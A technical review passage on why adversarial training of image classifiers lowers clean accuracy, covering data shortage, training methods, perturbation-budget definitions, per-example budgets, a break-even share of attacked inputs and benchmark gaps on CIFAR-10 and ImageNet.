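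A gap like that is a sign of overfitting, so Yang and colleagues tried dropout, a standard remedy that randomly switches off units of the network during training. Dropout worked well on SVHN, where it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES at weight 3 from 91.85% to 94.00% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.66% clean accuracy. Dropout helped much less on CIFAR-10, where it slightly lowered the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training, and the best clean accuracy of any robust network with dropout was 86.43%, more than seven points below ordinary training. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or less mean little.

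Yang and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff results from current training methods. Their experiments show that better training can recover some of the lost accuracy, but not that it can recover all of it, especially on CIFAR-10.

### Robustness takes more examples

Overfitting usually means that a model has too few examples for what it is trying to learn. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a dataset big enough for clean accuracy can be far too small for robustness. Their model is simpler than the one Tsipras and colleagues used. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input is a vector of d features,

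$$x \sim \mathcal N(y\,\theta^\star,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

where θ* is an unknown vector of length √d and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each feature.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, each entry of θ* is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. Let w be a single labelled example multiplied by its label. A simple classifier gives each new input x the score w·x and predicts the label from the score's sign. Most of w is noise, but it is unrelated to the noise in x, so it largely cancels when the 10,000 products are added up. Multiplied by the correct label, the score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is wrong less than once in a thousand times.

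An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 can shift every feature in the direction that lowers the score, for a total drop of 0.25 times the sum of the absolute values of w. The noise in w doesn't cancel in this sum, which is about 40,700. The attacker can therefore take about 10,200 off a typical score of 10,000, and robust accuracy is close to 50%. Averaging four examples halves the noise in w, so the attacker can remove only about 5,400, and the classifier is more than 99.9% accurate under attack.

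With n examples, the noise adds about εσ/√n per feature to the attacker's power, against a signal of 1, so n has to grow in proportion to ε²σ². A single example is enough for clean accuracy as long as σ is no more than a small constant times the fourth root of d. At that noise level, Schmidt and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed for robustness lies between

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d} \qquad\text{and}\qquad c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

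for constants c and c′ and budgets up to ¼, except for very small budgets, where one example is still enough. The upper figure comes from the averaging classifier. The lower one applies to every possible learning algorithm. With fewer examples, the expected robust error is almost ½, no better than always giving the same answer.

The gap depends on the kind of data. In a second model, each feature is either +1 or −1 and agrees with its class pattern slightly more than half the time. Rounding each feature to the nearer of the two values undoes any attack that changes each feature by less than 1, so one example is again enough for robustness. MNIST resembles this model, because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. When Schmidt and colleagues built a similar rounding step into their MNIST networks, the networks needed far fewer examples to become robust. The same step made no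 significant difference on CIFAR-10. This may partly explain why making a network robust lowers its clean accuracy so little on MNIST.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that, in the same Gaussian model, the extra examples need not have labels, because a learner can guess the labels and train on its guesses.

A shortage of examples explains why robust accuracy is low, but it doesn't yet explain why clean accuracy falls. In the Gaussian model, the averaging classifier classifies both clean and adversarial inputs well once it has enough data, and Tsipras and colleagues note that the tradeoff they study doesn't arise in this model.

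### How correct examples can raise clean error

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even though the altered inputs have correct labels, and even when a perfect predictor exists.

They studied linear regression, in which the model predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. The true outputs follow such a rule exactly, and the attacker can make only changes that leave the true output the same. The true rule therefore has zero error with or without an attack. But there are fewer training examples than features, so many rules fit the training data perfectly. The learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

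To put numbers on their three-feature example, suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃ and the training set is the single input (0, 0, 1) with output 1. The smallest weights that fit this data are (0, 0, 1), so the standard model outputs x₃ and ignores the other features.

Now add an altered copy of the training input, (1, 1, 0). Its true output is still 1. To fit both examples, the third weight has to be 1 and the first two have to add up to 1. The smallest weights that do this are (½, ½, 1), because splitting a total equally minimizes the sum of squares. The correct split is (1, 0), but nothing in the two examples reveals that. (A smaller change in the same direction, such as (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), gives the same weights.)

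How much this mistake costs depends on how the features vary. Let them be independent with mean zero, and let x₁ have a variance of 1 and x₂ a variance of 9. The standard model is wrong by x₁, so its mean squared error is 1. The new model is wrong by ½x₁ − ½x₂, and its mean squared error is

$$\tfrac14(1 + 9) = 2.5$$

However, the new model is more robust to an attacker who can add (1, 1, −1) to the input or subtract it. The new model's predictions don't change, so its error stays at 2.5, while the standard model's error rises to about 3.6 if x₁ is normally distributed. The extra example has therefore lowered robust error and raised clean error, although the true rule would make both zero.

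For the general case, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the standard model's clean error minus the new model's is

$$v^\top\Sigma v + 2\,w^\top\Sigma v$$

Here v is the part of the true rule the new model has learned from the altered inputs, w is the part it still misses, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The v-only term is the benefit of the new information and is never negative. The mixed term can be negative, because fitting one direction can add errors in another. In the example, v is (½, ½, 0) and w is (½, −½, 0), so the benefit is 2.5, the mixed term is −4, and the total is −1.5.

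The harm disappears if the learner's bias toward small weights matches the data. If x₁ and x₂ both had a variance of 1, the new model's error would be 0.5, lower than the standard model's. The harm also disappears once the examples cover every direction, because then only the true rule fits them.

Real networks are not linear, but they too can fit their training data in many ways, and the training procedure determines which one they learn. The harm can occur even when training minimizes the training loss. In an earlier paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan et al. (2019) found the same effect in a convex problem, where gradient descent can't get stuck at a poor solution.

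### Robust self-training

The diagnosis suggests a remedy. The standard model was fairly accurate on ordinary inputs, so the robust model should stay close to it on those inputs and differ only where robustness requires it. Robust self-training does this in three steps:

1. Train a standard model on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new model on both sets, with a loss that rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs and also penalizes errors under attack.

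In the three-feature example, robustness requires the first two weights to add up to 1. In the unlabelled inputs, x₂ varies much more than x₁, so putting weight on x₂ moves the predictions further from the standard model's. The permitted weights that keep the predictions closest to the standard model's are (0.9, 0.1, 1). Their mean squared error is 0.1 with or without the attack, lower than the standard model's in both cases. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the standard model, and its robust error equals its clean error.

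They then tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled pictures from a larger collection, a budget of 8/255 and a 20-step PGD attack:

| Training method | Unlabelled pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
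| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack improved for both methods. The improvement depended partly on the standard model's labels for the extra pictures. When the researchers used the pictures without those labels, only to make predictions stable under attack, clean accuracy was 83.2%.

Ordinary training also benefits from the extra images, so robust self-training should be compared with the 96.4% that ordinary training reaches with them. By that comparison, the loss in clean accuracy fell from 7.9 points to 4.6 for adversarial training and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES. The theorem's guarantee of no loss doesn't carry over to networks at this budget, but robust self-training removed about two-fifths of the loss without new human labels.

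For rotations and small shifts of an image, robust training didn't lower clean accuracy. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts gave 95.0% clean accuracy, against 94.6% for ordinary training, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%. How much robust training lowers clean accuracy, if at all, evidently depends on which changes the attacker can make.

### How far the best boundary has to move

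The linear example has a perfect predictor by construction. For classes that overlap, the case for coexistence rests on the theorem in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, which shows that the best decision region moves by at most order ε or √ε. Rachel Morris, Ryan Murray and Kerrek Stinson proved it in October 2026 for two classes, allowing any region of the input space as the classifier. They compared the region where the most robust classifier answers "positive" with that of the Bayes classifier, which picks the more likely class at every point. They measured the gap by the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any point of either region lies from the other, within a bounded part of the space. The √ε bound covers boundaries with corners. Both bounds assume that, near the boundary, one class becomes steadily more likely than the other with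 distance from it.

This is a distance between regions, not an error rate. The effect of a small displacement on accuracy depends on how many inputs lie in the strip that the boundary crosses. In the invented distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features, the average of those features lies within 0.03 of its mean for almost every example. Moving the averaging classifier's boundary by 0.06 in ℓ∞ distance could therefore put nearly all the examples of one class on the wrong side, reducing clean accuracy from over 99% to about 50%.

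Morris, Murray and Stinson also proved a version of the theorem for finite training sets. Even for the weaker √ε bound, the number of examples has to grow roughly as ε^(−3d/2), where d is the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images (d = 3,072) and a budget of ε = 8/255, that is about 10^6900 examples, ignoring constants. For photographs, the theorem therefore supports the view that robustness and accuracy can coexist in principle, but not that a real dataset is large enough to achieve both.

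### When more data widens the gap

If a shortage of data causes the tradeoff, more data should shrink it. Tsipras and colleagues tested this by training networks on different-sized subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, and the results seem to show the opposite. With few examples, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As the training set grew, the improvement shrank, and adversarial training eventually reduced clean accuracy.

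Tsipras and colleagues explain the early benefit as a form of data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of the training examples. A network trained on few examples benefits from learning that small changes don't alter the label. With plenty of data it no longer needs this, and the restriction on fragile features starts to lower its accuracy.

The experiment refutes the simplest version of the data-shortage account, in which each additional example narrows the gap. It doesn't show where the curves would go with much more data, and a theoretical result suggests caution about extrapolating them. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) analyzes the difference in clean loss between robust and standard training for a linear classifier on normally distributed data, in which feature j has a mean of μⱼ times the label. If the budget is larger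 than every μⱼ, the gap grows with each new example and levels off above zero. If the budget is smaller than every μⱼ, the gap also grows at first but later shrinks to zero.

The gap's early growth can continue through thousands of training examples. For features with a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1, the gap in Chen and colleagues' formula is still growing at 1,600 examples when the budget is half the mean, and at 10,000 when it is 99% of the mean. Someone who stopped at those sizes might conclude from the widening gap that the conflict is permanent.

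Even when the robust model's own clean performance falls, it can recover with more data. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, found that for budgets somewhat below the mean, the model's clean loss falls as data are added, then rises, then falls again. For budgets at or above the mean, the loss eventually rises with every further example.

These models use a linear loss, not an error rate. The gap that Chen and colleagues calculate is also never negative, so the models don't reproduce the cases in which Tsipras and colleagues saw robust training improve clean performance. They do show that a gap that widens with more data is compatible with both explanations.

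Raghunathan and colleagues ran their own version of the experiment on CIFAR-10 and found that the clean-accuracy gap narrowed as they added labelled images. They took this as a sign that the gap could vanish with unlimited data. That is a long extrapolation, since a gap remained even with all 50,000 of CIFAR-10's training images. But the narrowing gap and the gains from unlabelled and, later, generated images all suggest that a shortage of data accounts for a good part of the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

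## The view that the perturbation budget is to blame, and how to choose a budget

The data view and the training view both assume the usual definition of robustness, which requires a classifier to give every input within the budget the label of the original picture. This requirement is reasonable as long as the true label is the same for all of those inputs. But if a permitted change can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, or make a clear picture ambiguous, a classifier that correctly responds to the change is counted as fooled, and adversarial training teaches it to ignore a change it should notice. Some of the lost accuracy would then come from the requirement itself.

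### Counting only the changes that keep the true label

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, build the true label into the definition. They start from a reference classifier g, such as a person, whose answers count as correct. A change fools a classifier f only if f agreed with g beforehand, g gives the same answer before and after the change, and f does not. The adversarial risk is the probability that such a change exists within the budget:

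$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \Pr\big[f(x)=g(x),\ \text{and}\ f(x+\delta)\ne g(x)\ \text{for some}\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\ \text{with}\ g(x+\delta)=g(x)\big]$$

Training then minimizes the natural error plus β times this risk, where β is the weight on robustness.

Suggala and colleagues proved that if g is the Bayes classifier, then for any β, every classifier that minimizes the sum is also a Bayes classifier, so the tradeoff disappears. The result holds since the Bayes classifier minimizes both terms. It has the lowest possible natural error, and its adversarial risk is zero because its predictions always match g's.

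The theorem is true almost by construction, and its implications depend heavily on the choice of the reference classifier g. In the invented distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the Bayes classifier nearly always relies on the 10,000 weak features. If g is the Bayes classifier, an attack that reverses those features also reverses g's answer, so it no longer counts as adversarial and the conflict disappears. If g is instead a person who sees only the first feature, the attack doesn't change g's answer, so the conflict returns. Suggala and colleagues write that when g isn't Bayes optimal, the natural error pulls training towards the Bayes classifier, the adversarial risk pulls it towards g, and their relative weight determines the balance. A g that isn't Bayes optimal seems more realistic for photographs, since people supply the labels and can't see the faint patterns that networks use.

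They also showed that the usual definition does no harm under a margin condition, which requires a Bayes classifier to give the same answer everywhere within ε of each input, except for a set of inputs with total probability zero. If no Bayes classifier meets the condition, putting enough weight on robustness raises the clean error.

One of their examples has inputs spread evenly over two squares. The left square covers horizontal positions from −3 to −1, and the right square covers positions from 1 to 3. The label is +1 with probability 70% on the right and 30% on the left. A classifier that divides the plane at horizontal position 0 achieves the lowest possible clean error, 30%. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of up to 1 can't move any input across that line. With a budget of 2, the attacker can move half of the inputs across. Under the usual definition, the robust error is then 100% for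 that half and 30% for the rest, or 65% overall. A classifier that always answers +1 has a robust error of only 50%. Minimizing the usual robust error therefore favours the constant classifier, which raises the clean error from 30% to 50%.

Suggala and colleagues cite a user study by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter which suggests that CIFAR-10 does not meet the margin condition for ℓ∞ changes larger than 0.1, or about 25/255. They say it is an open question whether photographs meet the condition at the budgets researchers normally use.

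Adversarial training can still be necessary under the new definition. With unlimited data and a unique Bayes classifier, ordinary training would find that classifier, and it would be robust. But a classifier that is only close to optimal on clean inputs may not be robust. Suggala and colleagues constructed a linear classifier whose clean error is within two percentage points of the optimum but whose adversarial risk is at least 95%, because it puts tiny weights on many irrelevant features.

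### Probabilities that change inside the budget

A label can stay the same while the evidence for it weakens. Suppose 90% of people would call a blurred picture a cat and 10% a dog, and that after a small permitted change the split is 70 to 30. The right label is "cat" both times, but adversarial training, in its idealized form, rewards a network for assigning "cat" a probability of 90% on the changed picture too. Assigning the true 70% would incur a loss of about 0.12, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

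Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, propose comparing the network with the truth at the changed picture. Write p for the true label probabilities and q for the network's. The usual robust error and their replacement, SCORE (self-consistent robust error), differ in one symbol:

$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,q(\cdot|x')\big)\Big]$$

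$$R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|x')\,\|\,q(\cdot|x')\big)\Big]$$

A network that outputs the true probabilities everywhere has a SCORE of zero, so the best network for SCORE is also the best for clean inputs. Under the usual robust error, that network generally isn't optimal, even when the error is measured against the true probabilities.

Nobody knows the true probabilities at altered photographs, so nobody can minimize SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues get around this by replacing the divergence with a proper distance D, one that obeys the triangle inequality. They proved that

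$$\big|R^D_{\text{usual}} - C\big| \;\le\; R^D_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R^D_{\text{usual}} + C$$

where C is the average, over inputs, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. The upper bound means that lowering the usual error at first helps. The lower bound means that going on for too long hurts, because a usual error below C forces SCORE up again. In a one-dimensional example with C at about 0.12, SCORE began to rise roughly when the usual error fell to that level. The network had become smoother than the truth.

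For real training, they replaced the divergence with squared error. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES rose from 81.47% to 83.50%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 49.14% to 49.44%. With a larger network and a million generated images, clean accuracy rose from the published baseline of 85.97% to 88.61%, and robust accuracy from 60.73% to 61.04%. Much of the larger network's gain seems to come from a lower weight on robustness. Squared error gave 86.64% clean and 60.78% robust accuracy at weight 6, and 88.60% and 60.89% at weight 3.

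Pang and colleagues concede two points that limit what their definition can explain. First, they accept that the most likely label can reasonably be assumed constant within the budget. Ordinary robust accuracy and their version of it are then the same measure, so their objection is to the training loss. Second, they accept that a tradeoff remains when data are limited, which is the explanation offered under the training view.

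### Classifiers that ignore a real change

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for altered images that robust classifiers get wrong by keeping the original label. They chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which researchers had achieved strong robustness at large budgets. Some MNIST models are designed to resist ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 or 0.4, which means each pixel can change by up to 30% or 40% of the range from black to white.

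For each of 100 test digits, their program rotated and shifted training pictures of other digits slightly to find the one closest to the original. It then changed the original to look more like that picture, within the budget. A second version limited the number of changed pixels (ℓ0). It sorted the differing pixels into clusters and tried changing only some of them, since adding one stroke might be enough to make a new digit. Its successful attempts changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One of the authors also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget.

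Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them untouched. A change succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. Neither the program nor the author aimed at any particular classifier, so the same pictures could test all of them:

| Change | People agreed on a new digit | Standard network agreed with people | Adversarially trained network agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
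| ℓ∞, 0.3, by program | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4, by program | 37% | 51% | 16% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3, by hand | 26% | – | – |
| ℓ∞, 0.4, by hand | 88% | – | – |
| ℓ0, by program | 55% | 80% | 56% |

The last two columns cover only pictures for which people's most common answer had changed, about 20 in the first row, so the percentages there are rough. The adversarially trained network had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and of the rows with results for it, only the first stays within that budget. Every robust model in the study did worse than the standard network on all three sets of program-generated pictures.

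One of the models has been proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 pictures that the program had altered by 0.4, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade pictures it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but the model also kept its label on pictures that had become different digits.

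Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often on these pictures, and the drop was already visible at budgets below 0.1. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack helped, but networks with large budgets still did worse than a standard network.

Yang and colleagues found that no two MNIST training pictures with different labels lie within 0.737 of each other, but in these results a change of 0.3 was sometimes enough to make people see another digit. Evidently, possible pictures of different digits can lie much closer together than those in the training set.

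The experiment does not as easily explain lost clean accuracy, because the adversarially trained network labelled 99% of the ordinary digits correctly, just like the standard one. MNIST digits are centred and tidied, so ambiguous shapes rarely appear in the test set, and a classifier can ignore a real change without losing accuracy there. Large budgets can therefore cause excessive invariance without lowering clean accuracy.

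### Excessive margin and a separate budget for each picture

An input's margin is its distance from the decision boundary. Adversarial training tries to give every training picture a margin of at least ε. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that it moves the boundary unnecessarily far in certain adversarial directions, and that this lowers clean accuracy. According to *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022), the number of pictures with excessive margin grows with ε, and pictures near the boundary are the worst affected. Pushing the boundary away from one of these pictures can move it into a region that belongs to another class.

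Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy, helper-based adversarial training, adds a third term to the TRADES loss. Yang, Kong and Kim, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, write it out. If δ is the change that PGD finds, the loss for one picture is

$$\mathcal L\big(f(x),y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big) + \gamma\,\mathcal L\big(f(x+2\delta),\,\hat y\big)$$

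where ŷ is the label that a standard network gives to x + δ. The helper example, x + 2δ, goes twice as far in the same direction, and γ sets its weight. The network should keep its answer at x + δ but may change it by x + 2δ, which stops the boundary from drifting much beyond the budget.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report a notable improvement in accuracy without a loss of robustness. They describe the helper examples as wrongly labelled. At a budget of 8/255, a helper is at most 16/255 from the original, so a person would usually still see the original class. The method preserves accuracy mostly by giving up protection beyond the budget, and it doesn't depend on the true label having changed.

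Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, go further and blame the single budget itself. At 8/255, they argue, the permitted region around one CIFAR-10 picture of a bird contains pictures of deer, so a network that satisfied the training objective there would have to misclassify real deer. Other pictures could tolerate a much larger budget. Their algorithm therefore learns a budget for each picture:

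1. Use the same budget for every picture during the first ten or so passes through the data, because an untrained network would lose to every attack and the budgets would collapse.
2. After that, attack each picture with a budget slightly above its current one. If the network resists, raise the budget.
3. If it loses, attack with the current budget. Keep that budget if the network resists, and lower it slightly if not.
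4. Average the result with the picture's previous budget, so that it changes gradually.
5. Train on the attacked picture, or on the unaltered picture if the network gets even that one wrong.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 83.20% to 87.26%, while accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack at 8/255 fell from 42.36% to 41.16%. With a wider network, clean accuracy rose from 86.85% to 91.34% and accuracy under attack rose from 44.84% to 46.54%. Images with small learned budgets often looked ambiguous, and some visibly turned into another class at a budget of 16/255.

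*MMA Training* (2018) has a similar aim. It directly increases the margin of each correctly classified picture and treats that margin as the right ε for that picture. Results like these need to be confirmed with a strong attack, though. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) reports that MMA training was no more robust than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack.

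A recent experiment suggests why a smaller budget is enough for some pictures. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) singled out CIFAR-10 training pictures that the network classified correctly when clean but misclassified under an attack of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the budget. Reducing the training perturbations for these pictures to 0.8/255, or to zero, barely affected the network's final robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Doing the same for the other pictures badly damaged robustness. If the network misclassifies a picture at a tenth of the budget, it is unlikely to classify it correctly at the full budget, so the effort to protect that picture may be wasted. Researchers still disagree about this, and Wang and colleagues point out that several earlier methods give such pictures extra weight.

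### What a smaller budget gives up

Any form of adversarial training approaches ordinary training as its budget approaches zero, so clean accuracy will recover when the budget shrinks, whatever caused the loss. A recovery is evidence for the budget view only if the network stays as robust as before at the original budget. Balaji and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results come close to passing that test. Their ImageNet results don't. There they compared a ResNet-50 trained at a fixed 16/255 with one trained on individual budgets, using attacks that aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label:

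| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.80% | 0.64% | 0.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Fixed budget | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 44.71% | 35.82% |
| Individual budgets | 62.71% | 61.52% | 54.63% | 39.90% | 22.72% |

Individual budgets raise clean accuracy by almost 12 points but lower robust accuracy at the full budget of 16/255 by 13 points, more than a third of the protection. They are the better choice for someone who expects attacks of up to 8/255.

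Defenders of the data and training views can also point out that the tradeoff appears at small budgets. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training at 2/255 already reduced clean accuracy by about 2.6 points. That budget is less than a tenth of the 25/255 at which Sharif, Bauer and Reiter fooled people, so label changes can hardly account for the loss. The conventional budget of 8/255 is about a third of 25/255, so label changes probably explain a small part of the tradeoff at the usual budgets on colour photographs. Overconfident targets and excessive margin may explain a few more points, judging by what the repairs recover. The objection that the budget is to blame is much stronger at the large budgets common on MNIST, or at 32/255 on CIFAR-10, which some papers have attempted.

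### Choosing a budget in practice

Clean accuracy falls a little faster as the budget grows. In the same CIFAR-10 figures from Tsipras and colleagues, each additional 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by about 1.3 points up to 2/255, 1.6 points from there to 4/255, and 1.7 points from there to 8/255. Robustness is also best near the budget used in training. Balaji and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network trained at 2/255 did well against weak attacks and poorly against strong ones, while one trained at 8/255 did the reverse. Training slightly above the target budget can help, but only marginally. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), a network trained at 8.8/255 reached 82.13% clean accuracy and 51.65% robust accuracy at 8/255.

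Most papers use a conventional budget. Mądry and colleagues used 8/255 on CIFAR-10 in 2017, later researchers used the same number so that their results could be compared fairly, and RobustBench then made it a standard. ImageNet budgets varied more. Balaji and colleagues followed earlier work in using 16/255, which lowered their networks' clean accuracy by 20 to 25 points. A perturbation of that size can also change what an image appears to show. Tramèr and colleagues cite one that makes a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class. RobustBench's budget of 4/255 is much smaller. The rationale for both conventions is that the perturbation should not change the true label, which gives little information about what any real attacker would do.

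A budget for a deployed system should start from what the attacker can change and what they must preserve. People uploading banned pictures to a website that filters them can alter every pixel, and nobody compares the result with the original, so the changes can be plainly visible as long as viewers still get the content they want. A budget that allows only imperceptible changes is too small there. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign changes only a few pixels, but by any amount, which ℓ0 describes better than ℓ∞. The author of a malicious program has to keep the program working, a constraint unrelated to any limit on pixel values.

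The upper limit comes from the true label. Tramèr and colleagues define the smallest change that turns an input into a recognizable member of another class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\big\{\|\delta\| : \mathcal O(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\big\}$$

Here 𝒪 is human judgment, and ⊥ means that people can't assign any label. If the budget is above ε*(x), some of the images an attacker can produce belong to another class. A classifier is right to change its label on those images, so requiring the same label across the whole budget forces it to get them wrong.

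ε* varies from picture to picture, and no simple norm tracks it well. Tramèr and colleagues show two alterations of an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch, both with an ℓ2 length of 19. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds noise that nobody would notice. They also proved that finding a distance measure that always puts pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes is as hard as the classification task, because one could then label any picture by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. Without such a measure, the sensible way to check a proposed budget is to alter some pictures as meaningfully as the budget allows and ask people what they see, as Tramèr and colleagues did.

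A guarantee in one norm gives only a weak guarantee in another. If a network resists every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 picture, it is guaranteed to resist ℓ2 changes only up to 8/255, or about 0.03, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole change into a single input value. That is a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Conversely, resisting every ℓ2 change of up to 0.5 guarantees resistance to ℓ∞ changes only up to 2.3/255. A network may do better than these minimums, but confirming that requires testing. Tramèr and colleagues cite several studies in which robustness to one kind of small change reduced robustness to another.

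The size of the budget matters in the same way, since an MNIST network trained at 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4. The harm from a large budget is less confined to the size used in training. Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained at 0.2 already did worse than a standard one on their altered digits at budgets of 0.3 and above.

### A break-even share of attacked inputs

Even with a sensible budget, is robustness worth the accuracy it costs? Bunzel compares the loss to an insurance premium, and the size of an acceptable premium depends on how often the trouble occurs. Let s be the share of inputs that an attacker alters within the budget. Switching from a standard model to a robust one loses L points of accuracy on the other inputs and gains G points on the attacked ones. The two models make equally many mistakes when

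$$(1-s)\,L = s\,G, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s^* = \frac{L}{L+G}$$

The robust model is more accurate overall if attackers alter more than s* of the inputs. Take a clean loss of 7.59 points and a robust accuracy of 53.44%, which are Bunzel's averages for CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, and assume that the standard model has no robust accuracy at all. Then

$$s^* = \frac{7.59}{7.59+53.44} \approx 12.4\%$$

The assumption that a standard network has zero accuracy under attack is nearly right even when attackers can't see the model. Balaji and colleagues attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network with images made against a separately trained copy, and its accuracy fell to 5.02%. Their adversarially trained network kept 62.77% under the same kind of attack. Its accuracy on clean images was 8.65 points lower than the standard network's, so the break-even share is 13%.

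The formula is just as useful for choosing between two robust models. Applied to the ResNet-18 figures that Zhang and colleagues published for TRADES, it gives a price for each increase in the weight on robustness:

| Change in weight | Clean loss | Robust gain | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 4.30 | 18.15 | 19% |
| 1 to 3 | 3.19 | 4.99 | 39% |
| 3 to 5 | 2.10 | 0.97 | 68% |

The last step makes sense only for a model that faces attacks on most of its inputs. In the same comparison for Balaji and colleagues' ImageNet networks, the fixed budget of 16/255 beats individual budgets only if more than 47% of inputs carry an attack of that size.

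The calculation treats s as fixed, but attackers choose when to attack. A model that is easy to fool may attract more of them, and a robust model may lead them to use methods outside the budget, where it has no advantage. Attackers can also choose their pictures. If a model resists attacks on 53.44% of pictures, and the outcomes are independent, an attacker with five pictures has a 96% chance of finding at least one that works. Against an attacker who needs only one success, the gain from robustness is far smaller than G.

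Errors also differ in cost. If a mistake on an attacked input costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even share becomes

$$s^* = \frac{L}{L+kG}$$

With the CIFAR-10 averages, the break-even share of attacked inputs falls from 12.4% to 1.4% when k = 10, meaning that a mistake on an attacked input is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one. This might be true of a malware detector, since the attacked inputs are the ones that do the damage. If ordinary mistakes are ten times as harmful instead, the share rises to 59%, and few systems are attacked that often.

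## How much accuracy robustness costs in current models

The break-even share depends on L, the clean accuracy that a robust model loses, but L is often hard to work out from published results. Papers on robustness normally compare a new model's clean and robust accuracy with those of earlier robust models, but rarely report how accurate the same network would be after ordinary training. Bunzel published VanillaBench in July 2026 to provide this missing baseline. It compares all 186 robust models on four RobustBench tracks with standard, or "vanilla", models.

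### The gap to standard models

The size of the gap depends on the choice of standard model. Bunzel took one group of references from Papers with Code, a public collection of leaderboards: the best standard model, the median one, the median of the top ten, and the best one available in the year when each robust model appeared. A second kind of reference is a standard model with the same architecture as the robust one, which comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training. Average gaps are in percentage points of clean accuracy:

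| Track | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best standard model | Gap to matching architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 | 17.47 |
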